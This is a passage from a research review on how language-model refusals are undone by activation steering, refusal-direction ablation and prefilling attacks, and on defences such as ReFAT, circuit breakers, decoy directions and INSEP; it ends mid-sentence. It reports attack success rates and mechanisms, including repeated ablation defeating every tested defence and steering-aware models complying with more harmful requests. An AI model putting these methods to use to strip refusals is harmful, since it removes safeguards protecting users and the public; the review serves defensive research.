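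### What can a forced answer show?

Critics of the fragility argument object that steering can force a model to produce almost anything. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote racist abuse when researchers clamped a hatred feature far beyond its normal range. Such output shows that a model can produce the text, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do without steering.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a formal version of this objection in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces one activation at a given place in the network. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so a steered activation will almost certainly match none of them. The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and a prompted one as a smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero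 for all parameters or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero. One example with a non-zero distance rules out the first possibility.

They also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The prompt with the closest activations was usually the original one, which the model still refused.

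The theorem rules out only exact matches, so it proves less than it seems to. Even a push too weak to change a single word would move the activation to a point that no prompt can reach. To prevent a refusal, a prompt only needs to change the part of the activation that controls refusal. Some prompts do this, including Arditi and colleagues' nonsense string and the disguised requests in Yeo and colleagues' study. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

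Their comparison of attacks is more persuasive. A simple attack on the opening of the reply raised Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance from 4 to 93 per cent, and steering raised it to 99. On a version hardened by training against internal disturbances, the simple attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. A model that resists an attack from outside can therefore still fail when someone alters it from inside. But the evidence comes from one outside attack and one model, since the other six models failed both tests badly. The researchers also relied on phrase matching, which is an unreliable measure for steered text.

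### Does internal weakness predict failure under prompts?

If models that are more vulnerable to tampering tended to be more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, steering experiments would also be informative about models that the public can only reach through a chat window. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology to varying degrees. They attacked each version with five methods that change the prompt and six that change the activations or parameters.

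Model versions that were vulnerable to altered activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Brief retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a secret prompt attack. Retraining matched or beat it in 60 versions, but the correlations were weaker, and the clearest were for retraining on harmless data and removing some parameters, not for altered activations.

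The evidence for refusals is weaker. Among nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them trained to refuse robustly, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of five ordinary prompt attacks, though tampering success did predict the success of a commercial multi-message attack. Nine models are too few to be conclusive. The 65 versions are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they came from the same original model and mostly from eight training runs.

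Tampering is useful as a pessimistic test. A model that withstands it will probably withstand prompts too, but one that fails might still withstand them. This supports a limited form of the argument that safety training is fragile. Steering reveals a weakness worth investigating, but it doesn't measure the danger from ordinary users.

### How large a push does it take?

Knowing how large a change is needed to undo refusals would also help decide between the two views. If any disturbance could undo them, safety training would be very fragile. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that random noise, or storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, may be enough to weaken safety. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that small shifts in activations can trigger unsafe answers, and measures a model's sensitivity by how improbable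 its original reply becomes after a shift. Yet the random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tried undid far fewer refusals than ablating the refusal direction does, so safety training is vulnerable mainly to particular changes.

A fair test would also include behaviors unrelated to safety. Researchers could compare the minimum steering strength that makes a model stop refusing with the minimum that makes it switch languages or abandon its usual format. Safety training would have a specific weakness if refusals disappeared at a much lower strength. If all these behaviors changed at about the same strength, the experiments would mostly show that language models are easy to steer.

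It is also unclear whether larger models need larger pushes. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three sizes of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about refusing, and found that the effect shrank with size. They fitted the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where *y* is the largest effect and *x* the number of parameters in billions. For the three models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, it gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. Almost the whole decline thus lies between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass through almost any three points, so the fit is no evidence of a general law. Arditi and colleagues' ablation still worked at 72 billion parameters. Evidence on the much larger commercial models of 2026 would matter more, but outsiders can't steer those.

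### Models that notice or resist steering

Large models sometimes recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while strengthening an SAE feature unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability and began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering was still on.

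Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of steered responses, compared with less than 1 per cent for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. With an added instruction to stop and return to the topic if necessary, the 70B model's rate of successful recovery rose to 14.8 per cent.

The model could have corrected itself without detecting the steering, because off-topic text alone is evidently enough to trigger a correction. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, more often than the steered model did. The improvement after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text that followed a self-correction scored 54.5 for relevance, while text that followed an equally long on-topic passage scored 30.4. Either the wording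 of the correction helps more than ordinary on-topic text, or something inside the model counteracts the steering.

McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, and their result may not apply to it. A model that only checks whether its answer is relevant could notice that it has answered a question about probability by discussing body positions. It would find nothing to correct in a harmful answer to a harmful request, because that answer is on topic.

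Models can also learn to report steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect an added concept and name it. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of concepts that were not in its training and named 71.2 per cent correctly, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Before the training, no model detected more than about 8 per cent, and the paper notes that Lindsey had earlier found detection unreliable in Claude models. But in a test on Gemma 2, detection mostly failed for vectors that pointed in quite different directions from those used in training.

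Learning to notice steering didn't help the models resist it. After the training, all five models tested on factual questions were easier to steer towards a wrong answer, and in Gemma 2 the success rate rose from 14 to 40 per cent. This was partly because the original models often became incoherent under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened refusals when no steering was applied. One Qwen model went from complying with 1 per cent of harmful requests to 23 per cent. Under steering, it complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original did. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model uses the signal to report the steering, but has no mechanism that uses it to counteract the steering.

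## Can a model be trained so that its refusals survive interference?

Training models to report steering didn't help them resist it, but other training methods reward the refusal itself. Some disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Others change what happens once the model starts a harmful answer, or make the refusal direction hard to find. Most defend against one kind of interference, the ablation of the refusal direction, which is often called abliteration when it is built into a model's parameters.

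### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, measured how successful prompts from four kinds of jailbreak attack shifted a model's average activation. In all three models they tested, the shift pointed largely against the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Ablating this direction could therefore stand in for many different jailbreaks during training, and it takes far less computing than searching for jailbreaks one by one.

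Their method, ReFAT, minimises

$$L = -\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{refusal} \mid h,\ \text{ablated})\big] - (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{refusal} \mid h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid b)\big]$$

where *h* is a harmful request, *b* is a harmless one, and *p* is the probability of ablating the refusal direction on a harmful request.

Each training step uses a batch of harmful and harmless requests. On some of the harmful requests, the training program ablates the refusal direction, runs the model, and adjusts the parameters to make the refusal in the training data more probable. Training can raise this probability only by making refusals depend on something other than the ablated direction. On harmless requests, the program ablates nothing and makes the helpful answer more probable. Every few steps, it recalculates the refusal direction from a small sample, because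 the direction moves as the parameters change. After training, the model runs without ablation.

The table gives the results in per cent, before and after training.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests answered, no interference | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| Harmful requests answered under ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |
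| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 97.2 → 97.6 | 92.4 → 88.4 | 89.2 → 88.7 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 65.9 → 65.2 | 58.9 → 58.2 | 52.0 → 52.4 |

Training on the same refusals without ablation left compliance under ablation at 44 to 70 per cent, so most of the protection came from using ablation during training. In the failures that Yu and colleagues print, a nonsense string had made the model switch to Italian or slang. The refusal direction carries over between languages, but these contexts differ greatly from the plain English requests used in training.

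Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, calculated one refusal direction in advance and ablated it at random places during training. At layer *l* and token *t*, the activation becomes

$$x' = x - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,(\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Ablation happens only where both are 1, so with *p* = 0.5 it affects about a quarter of the places. The team also began some of the training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and taught the model to refuse from there. This addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues called shallow alignment.

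The training reduced harmful compliance under ablation from 92.5 to 0.2 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9 per cent to zero in Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4 to 36.9 per cent in Llama 2 7B. For Mistral 7B, Xie and colleagues tested only a direction taken from another version of the model, and compliance fell from 94.8 per cent to zero. In Llama 3, the training also worked against independent refusal directions of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues had found, which makes it less likely that it protects only against the direction it used.

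General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Llama 3's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4 per cent, and its conversation rating fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. The trained models refused between 8.5 and 30.5 per cent of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals. Xie and colleagues don't report this rate for the original models, so it isn't clear how much of this over-refusal came from the training.

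The amount of ablation matters a great deal. In a separate comparison on Llama 3, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 cut compliance under ablation from 73.5 to 3.3 per cent. Because of the two random draws, these settings ablate 9 and 25 per cent of the places respectively. Over-refusal rose from 23.5 to 28.5 per cent, and reached 49.5 per cent when the team ablated everywhere.

ReFAT recalculates the direction during training and works, but when Xie and colleagues tried this, compliance under ablation was 75.8 per cent. They found that the recalculated directions were unstable. ReFAT must avoid this problem somehow, but neither study shows how.

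### Training against the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training doesn't assume that the refusal direction is the weak point. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, an optimisation procedure looks for the most damaging disturbance to each harmful request. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, training solves

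$$\min_\theta\; L(\text{refusal} \mid x + \delta^*;\theta), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon} L(\text{harmful answer} \mid x + \delta;\theta)$$

where *L* is low when the model finds the named reply probable. The search on the right finds a disturbance $\delta^*$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that makes the harmful answer as probable as possible. The training on the left then teaches the model to refuse despite it. As the model improves, the search has to find new disturbances.

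Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with ordinary refusal training and a related method that disturbs the model's input. In Llama 3 8B, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 8.6 per cent to zero. It fell from 48.8 to 6.8 per cent when the attacker had already begun the harmful answer, and from 19.7 to 0.9 per cent when the attacker used an optimised nonsense string. Ordinary refusal training alone brought these three rates down to zero, 13.5 and 3.9 per cent, so it accounts for much of the improvement. The combined training lowered the model's general knowledge score from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, and the model still answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests.

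In Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat an older form of adversarial training on all but one measure, and the older form needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. The researchers suspect that their judge sometimes wrongly flagged safe replies, which would make the true compliance rates lower than reported. They didn't test ablation of the refusal direction, and later studies disagree widely about how well the method withstands it.

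### Redirecting the activations behind a harmful answer

Refusal training mainly affects whether a model starts a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead targets the activations a model has while writing one. These should be much the same whichever jailbreak produced the answer, so the method doesn't need examples of jailbreaks.

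The training data include harmful answers with the requests removed, because the requests would trigger refusals and the model would no longer have the activations that the method is meant to change. On these texts, training minimises

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(x, x_0)\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original model's activation, *x* is the activation in the model being trained, and cos is their cosine similarity. The quantity reaches zero once the two are perpendicular. On harmless conversations and ordinary refusals, training instead minimises the distance between *x* and $x_0$. BLOCK-EM penalises changes to features that could cause misalignment, whereas a circuit breaker forces a change wherever the text is harmful. Later layers then receive an activation unlike the one they need to continue the answer, and the model may write gibberish instead of a refusal.

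| Harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No interference | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Harmful answer already begun | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Activations steered | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |

Conversation ratings fell by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale in both models. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, later checked over-refusal in a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. That model answered 95.6 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 94.8 per cent for the original model.

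Xie and colleagues report a much larger drop in ability with circuit breakers, with Llama 3's mathematics score falling from 75.4 to 42.8 per cent. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because their table gives the same mathematics and general knowledge scores for Llama 3 and Mistral with circuit breakers, and both scores are close to the original Mistral's. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, found that circuit breakers left Llama 3's mathematics score almost unchanged, at 70.8 per cent, compared with 70.2 without them.

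The protection from circuit breakers doesn't carry over reliably to other models. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers reduced compliance under ablation from 85 per cent to zero in Yi 1.5 9B, but only from 91 to 78 per cent in Qwen3 8B and from 67 to 65 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Stronger interference has since defeated circuit breakers in models where simple ablation had failed.

### Refusals that give reasons

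Most refusals are short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this makes the signal for refusal easy to isolate. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines to help and explains the ethical reasons. For example, a reply to a question about phishing first explains what email spoofing is. The researchers trained three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers.

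The table counts every response that the judge didn't score as a refusal as compliance.

| Model | Answered under ablation, original | Answered under ablation, after training | General knowledge, before → after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.3% | 7.3% | 47.5 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.9% | 9.1% | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.4% | 3.3% | 60.9 → 59.6 |

Without ablation, the trained models refused every harmful request in the test. The study doesn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method that trains a model on thousands of refusals.

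The judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so it might have counted a response that gave only the neutral overview as a refusal. Some low rates may also be due to damage to the model. With ablation, 11 per cent of the trained Llama 2's responses were incoherent, while the original's were all coherent. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on short refusals of the same requests, so it can't separate the effect of the longer format from that of extra refusal training. However, Yu and colleagues' results suggest that extra training on ordinary refusals alone wouldn't produce such low rates.

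Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Ablation reduced this distance by 38 per cent in the original version of the smaller Qwen but by only 13 per cent in the trained version. The explanation fits Llama 2 less well. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the original model and 61 in the trained one, yet the trained model refused far more often. This distance therefore can't determine whether a model refuses.

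### Writing refusal under an alias

A defence can also try to mislead whoever measures the refusal direction. Truong did this by editing a model's parameters directly, without any further training. In the simplest case, wherever a layer would write a certain amount of the refusal direction $\hat r$ into the residual stream, the edited layer writes the same amount of a random vector *a*. If *o* is the layer's original output, the new output is

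$$o' = o - (\hat r \cdot o)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot o)\,a$$

By itself, this alias wouldn't trigger a refusal in later layers. Truong therefore also edits the parts of those layers that read from the residual stream, so that they respond to the altered activations much as they did to the originals.

For ablation, Truong reports refusal scores instead of compliance rates. Ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 in the original Llama 3 8B and from 10.2 to 7.8 in the version with aliases. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the score from 7.1 to -16.0 without aliases and from 7.2 to -1.3 with them. Truong acknowledges that ablation still partly succeeded in Gemma. Without ablation, the original versions of both models complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the versions with aliases complied with 1 per cent.

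Llama 3's scores fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.8 per cent in mathematics and from 69.1 to 68.8 in general knowledge. Gemma's fell more, from 56.2 to 33.6 per cent in mathematics and from 74.1 to 69.3 in general knowledge. Truong doesn't report over-refusal.

A developer would have to apply the aliases before releasing the model, because anyone with the original parameters can ablate those instead. The same is true of the other defences described here. The original versions of Llama 3 and the other test models are already public, so the experiments show what a developer could do with a future model.

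### A decoy for the average

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal direction unchanged and add a second, larger difference between harmful and harmless requests. They repurpose a few little-used neurons so that each takes the refusal component of the activation as input and adds a vector along a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal. When the refusal component *a* is clearly positive, the size of this vector is roughly proportional to $a^2$. The vector is small for harmless requests, whose refusal component is small or negative.

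Two dimensions are enough to show how this misleads an average. Let the first number be refusal and the second the decoy. In the original model, harmful requests average (2, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0), and ablating that direction removes all of the refusal signal. Now suppose the neurons add 10 along the decoy direction on harmful requests. The harmful average becomes (2, 10), and the difference, scaled to length 1, is about (0.20, 0.98). It points almost entirely at the decoy. Ablating this direction from the refusal signal (2, 0) gives

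$$(2, 0) - 0.39 \times (0.20,\ 0.98) \approx (1.92,\ -0.38)$$

so 96 per cent of the refusal signal survives.

The example assumes that the ablation acts on the refusal signal before the decoy joins it. If the ablation acted on the combined activation (2, 10), it would remove both. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong decoy keeps the measured direction nearly perpendicular to refusal, but this alone doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, as the example shows. Their experiments support this. With random decoys perpendicular to refusal, Llama 3 8B still answered 72.3 per cent of harmful requests under ablation, compared with 85.1 per cent without a defence.

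The team therefore optimised the decoy directions. The procedure repeatedly measured and ablated the refusal direction in the defended model, and adjusted the decoys until ablation barely changed the output. Other terms in the objective preserved refusals and harmless answers, and one made refusals begin with words of refusal. Without that last term, the model could agree to a request and then refuse it mid-sentence. One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre processor, while the rival methods that Muhamed and colleagues tested took one to 15 hours.

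| Model | Harmful requests answered under ablation (%) | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 → 1.8 | 94.8 → 91.6 | 68.1 → 66.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 → 5.0 | 98.0 → 93.6 | 71.3 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 → 8.0 | 94.8 → 100.0 | 76.6 → 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 → 0.0 | 80.4 → 83.2 | 73.4 → 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 60.1 → 60.1 |
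| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 → 2.0 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 70.3 → 70.3 |

A further edit to Llama 3 raised the share of harmless requests it answered to 99.2 per cent without weakening the defence against ablation. The defence worked less well against an automated tool that searches for the most effective edit to the parameters. With this tool, the original Llama 3 answered 88.7 per cent of harmful requests and the defended version answered 18 per cent. The decoys gave limited protection against jailbreaks that reword a request, which succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent in the original.

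### Making the two averages coincide

In INSEP, the newest of these defences, training brings harmful and harmless requests together along the refusal direction, so that the difference in means has little left to measure. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, calculate how far each activation extends along the direction and minimise the separability

$$d = \frac{(m_h - m_b)^2}{v_h + v_b}$$

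where $m_h$ and $m_b$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests, and $v_h$ and $v_b$ are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 8. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9, it falls to 0.02. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because the numerator and the denominator would shrink together.

Each training step selects the requests in a batch that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts the model to make them overlap more. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and harmless answers, and train it to refuse even when its reply begins by agreeing.

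A model can still refuse after this training because harmful and harmless requests overlap only along the direction found by the difference in means. In Llama 3.2 1B, that direction no longer distinguished the two kinds of request after training (its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.488), but another direction still separated them almost perfectly. Ablating this other direction didn't remove the refusals either, so it evidently reflects what the requests are about without controlling what the model does. This is another case where the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that produces it.

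Brugere and colleagues tested the defence on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks: four that remove refusals by changing the model's parameters, and one that starts the model's reply with words of agreement. They report a harm score from 0 to 1 instead of a compliance rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation gave a score of 0.80 without the defence and 0.05 with it. The most effective of the five attacks gave 0.85 without the defence and 0.17 with it. Over-refusal rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, and general knowledge stayed the same. Averaged over all the models and attacks, the defence reduced the harm score from 0.50 to 0.08.

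The requests used in the attacks mostly came from the same public collections as those used in INSEP's training. In one model, the defence also held against ablation based on a different collection. But Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. When attackers could measure the direction at several places in the prompt, the worst harm score in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.33. Training on all these places reduced it to 0.13.

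### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Brugere and colleagues surveyed how earlier defences had been evaluated. No defence built against ablation had been tested against more than one ablation attack, compared with more than four other defences, or tried on more than five models. The table shows part of their survey.

| Defence | Models | Rival defences tested | Refusal direction ablated? | Over-refusal measured? |
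|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| ReFAT | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Random ablation (Xie and colleagues) | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Latent adversarial training | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Extended refusals | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Refusal aliases | 2 | 4 | Yes | No |

Even studies that ablated the refusal direction in the same model are hard to compare. Three of them tested Llama 3 8B and some of the same defences, with these percentages of harmful requests answered under ablation:

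| Study | No defence | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yu and colleagues | 53.3 | – | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | 92.5 | 1.2 | 91.0 | – |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 85.1 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Latent adversarial training looks almost useless in two of these studies and very effective in the third. The undefended model's rate also varies, so the studies must differ in the strength of the interference, the requests used, or the way answers were judged. For example, Yu and colleagues set the refusal component to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero.

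The results for over-refusal conflict just as much. Yu and colleagues found that the model with latent adversarial training answered 98 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, but Muhamed and colleagues found that it answered only 20.8 per cent. For ReFAT, the figures were 97.6 and 60.4 per cent. The teams may have tested different versions of the defended models. Over-refusal may also explain why Muhamed and colleagues measured low compliance with harmful requests, since a model that refuses most things will refuse most harmful requests too.

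Brugere and colleagues tried to solve this problem by retraining seven defences on the same models and combining the results into one score,

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{knowledge after}}{\text{knowledge before}}\right)$$

where directness is the share of replies that address the question. Taking the minimum stops a model from making up for one serious fault with good results elsewhere. Latent adversarial training, for instance, reduced harm in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model then refused 86 per cent of harmless requests, so its combined score could be at most about 0.14.

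| Defence | Average harm (lower is better) | Average combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Refusal aliases ranked second on harm but last on the combined score, because they often damaged the model. With them, only 17 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's replies addressed the question. ReFAT did worse than no defence, though it had done much better in the original study.

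This comparison is fairer than comparing figures across papers, but it still favours INSEP. Brugere and colleagues designed both the defence and the combined score, and they ran the rival methods at their published default settings, which may not suit the models tested. Tuning raised the combined scores of most of the defences they tuned, by up to 0.32. One of the five attacks also uses replies that begin with agreement, which INSEP trains against and most of the other defences don't. Without that attack, INSEP still came first on seven of the eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best tuned rival reached 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP at its default settings. INSEP's lead therefore seems real, at least against these attacks, though its size is uncertain.

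The decoy defence came out too late for this comparison, and INSEP came out too late for the hardest test in Muhamed and colleagues' study. In that test, the attacker measured the refusal direction again after each ablation, for up to eight rounds. Every defence tested on Llama 3 8B eventually failed. At the worst point, the model answered 60 per cent of harmful requests with ReFAT, 65 per cent with a version of the decoys designed for repeated attacks, and 75 per cent with circuit breakers. The lowest peak was 58 per cent, with another training-based defence. The repeated ablation also damaged the models. After eight rounds, conversation ratings were between 5.8 and 5.9 out of 10 for the decoys and circuit breakers and 4.0 for ReFAT, compared with 7.9 for the original model.

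## Can steering be used to protect a running model?

A developer who wants a model to keep refusing despite interference has to change its parameters before release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can more simply steer it towards refusing, much as other researchers have steered models towards secure code, and can adjust or stop the steering at any time. But adding a refusal direction to every request also affects harmless ones, such as the question about yoga that Gemma refused.

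### Turning up a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small safety-trained model from Microsoft. They had the model refuse one plainly harmful request and noted 52 SAE features active during the refusal. They then clamped each feature to a high value on a sample of 250 requests. Most of the features made little difference, but one raised refusals of harmful requests from 58 to 97 per cent. The table gives this feature's results on the full tests, in per cent.

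| | Unsteered | Moderate clamp | Strong clamp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

A rise in over-refusal was predictable, but the loss of ability was more surprising. The steered model didn't refuse any of the test questions but got more of them wrong, and on the multiple-choice test it picked answer C far too often. Passing the activations through the SAE without changing any feature barely affected the scores, so the SAE itself didn't cause the loss.

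To test whether the problem was specific to refusal, the team clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of the self. Test scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that feature steering in general degrades performance. They are probably right, since Anthropic's study of bias features also found that accuracy fell sharply under strong steering. But their own evidence is limited, because they used only one control feature, and it had been active in the same refusal as the others.

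Gentler steering has smaller side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mild clamp on a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8 to 72.8 per cent and of harmless ones from 3.1 to 6.9 per cent. The knowledge score fell by 2.4 points and the mathematics score rose slightly. In Phi-3 Mini, mild clamps on two refusal features cut the success rate of attacks using optimised nonsense strings from 54 to 8 per cent and lowered the general knowledge score by 4.6 points. However, the team had optimised those strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could query the steered model might find more effective ones.

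The study also tested attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several messages. Strong steering reduced their average success rate from 56 to 33 per cent. A written safety instruction reduced it to 29 per cent and hardly affected the model's ability. But in another part of the study, the attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time with what seems to be the same instruction. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the judge model. The results vary too much to tell which method is better.

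### Steering only when a request looks harmful

If steering damages harmless answers, an obvious remedy is to leave harmless requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two directions. A condition vector *c*, computed from harmful and harmless requests, detects whether a request is harmful. A refusal vector *v*, computed from the openings of refusals and of helpful answers, makes the model refuse. Leaving out a rescaling step, the method is

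$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } \dfrac{|c \cdot x|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert} > \theta \\[2mm] x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector, and $\theta$ is a threshold chosen on training examples. At some layers, harmful requests score lower than harmless ones, so those layers need the opposite comparison.

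Conditional steering raised Qwen 1.5's refusal rate from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent on harmful requests, but only from zero to 2.2 per cent on harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, which had little safety training, the rate rose from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent on harmful requests and from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent on harmless ones. The training and test requests covered the same 45 categories of harm, so these results show how well the method handles familiar kinds of harm.

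O'Brien and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which steers the model only when a separate language model classifies a request as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9 per cent of harmful requests and 9.1 per cent of harmless ones, and its test scores returned almost to normal. It refused about 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests than with constant steering because the classifier missed some of them. Even these results may be optimistic, since the classifier came from the same project as the test requests.

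A detector can also wrongly flag harmless requests that are unlike those in its training data. In a later comparison by the developers of a rival method, conditional steering reduced three models' scores on two mathematics tests to zero. They think the detector mistook the problems for harmful requests. Better tuning might have prevented this, but a company would first have to know that mathematics triggered the detector.

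For a specialised assistant, Lee and colleagues have the operator define one permitted subject, such as health, and steer towards refusal on everything else, rather than list what the model should refuse. This also worked for subjects that were absent from the training data, including gambling and malware, because the detector only had to recognise the permitted subject. It worked less well when the permitted subject resembled others. Legal questions, for instance, were harder to separate than hate speech. The rule is no use for a general assistant, and it wouldn't stop a harmful question about the permitted subject.

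### A push that vanishes on harmless requests

A threshold makes an all-or-nothing decision. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace it with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different push for every activation:

$$x' = x + \lambda \Delta x$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations on harmless (benign) requests and those of $H_m$ activations on harmful ones, and let every column of *R* be the same refusal vector *r*. The matrix should satisfy

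$$\Delta H_b = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

The first equation, the null-space condition, requires each row of $\Delta$ to be perpendicular to every harmless activation, so that multiplying a harmless activation by $\Delta$ gives zero. The method first finds the directions in which harmless activations have no component, then fits the second equation by regression using only those directions.

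Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose that all harmless activations are multiples of (4, 3). The direction *n* = (-0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to them. Take a harmful activation (1, 2) and a refusal vector *r* = (0, 3). Since *n* · (1, 2) = 1, the matrix that multiplies *r* by the component along *n* meets both conditions:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

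With $\lambda = 1$, the two activations become

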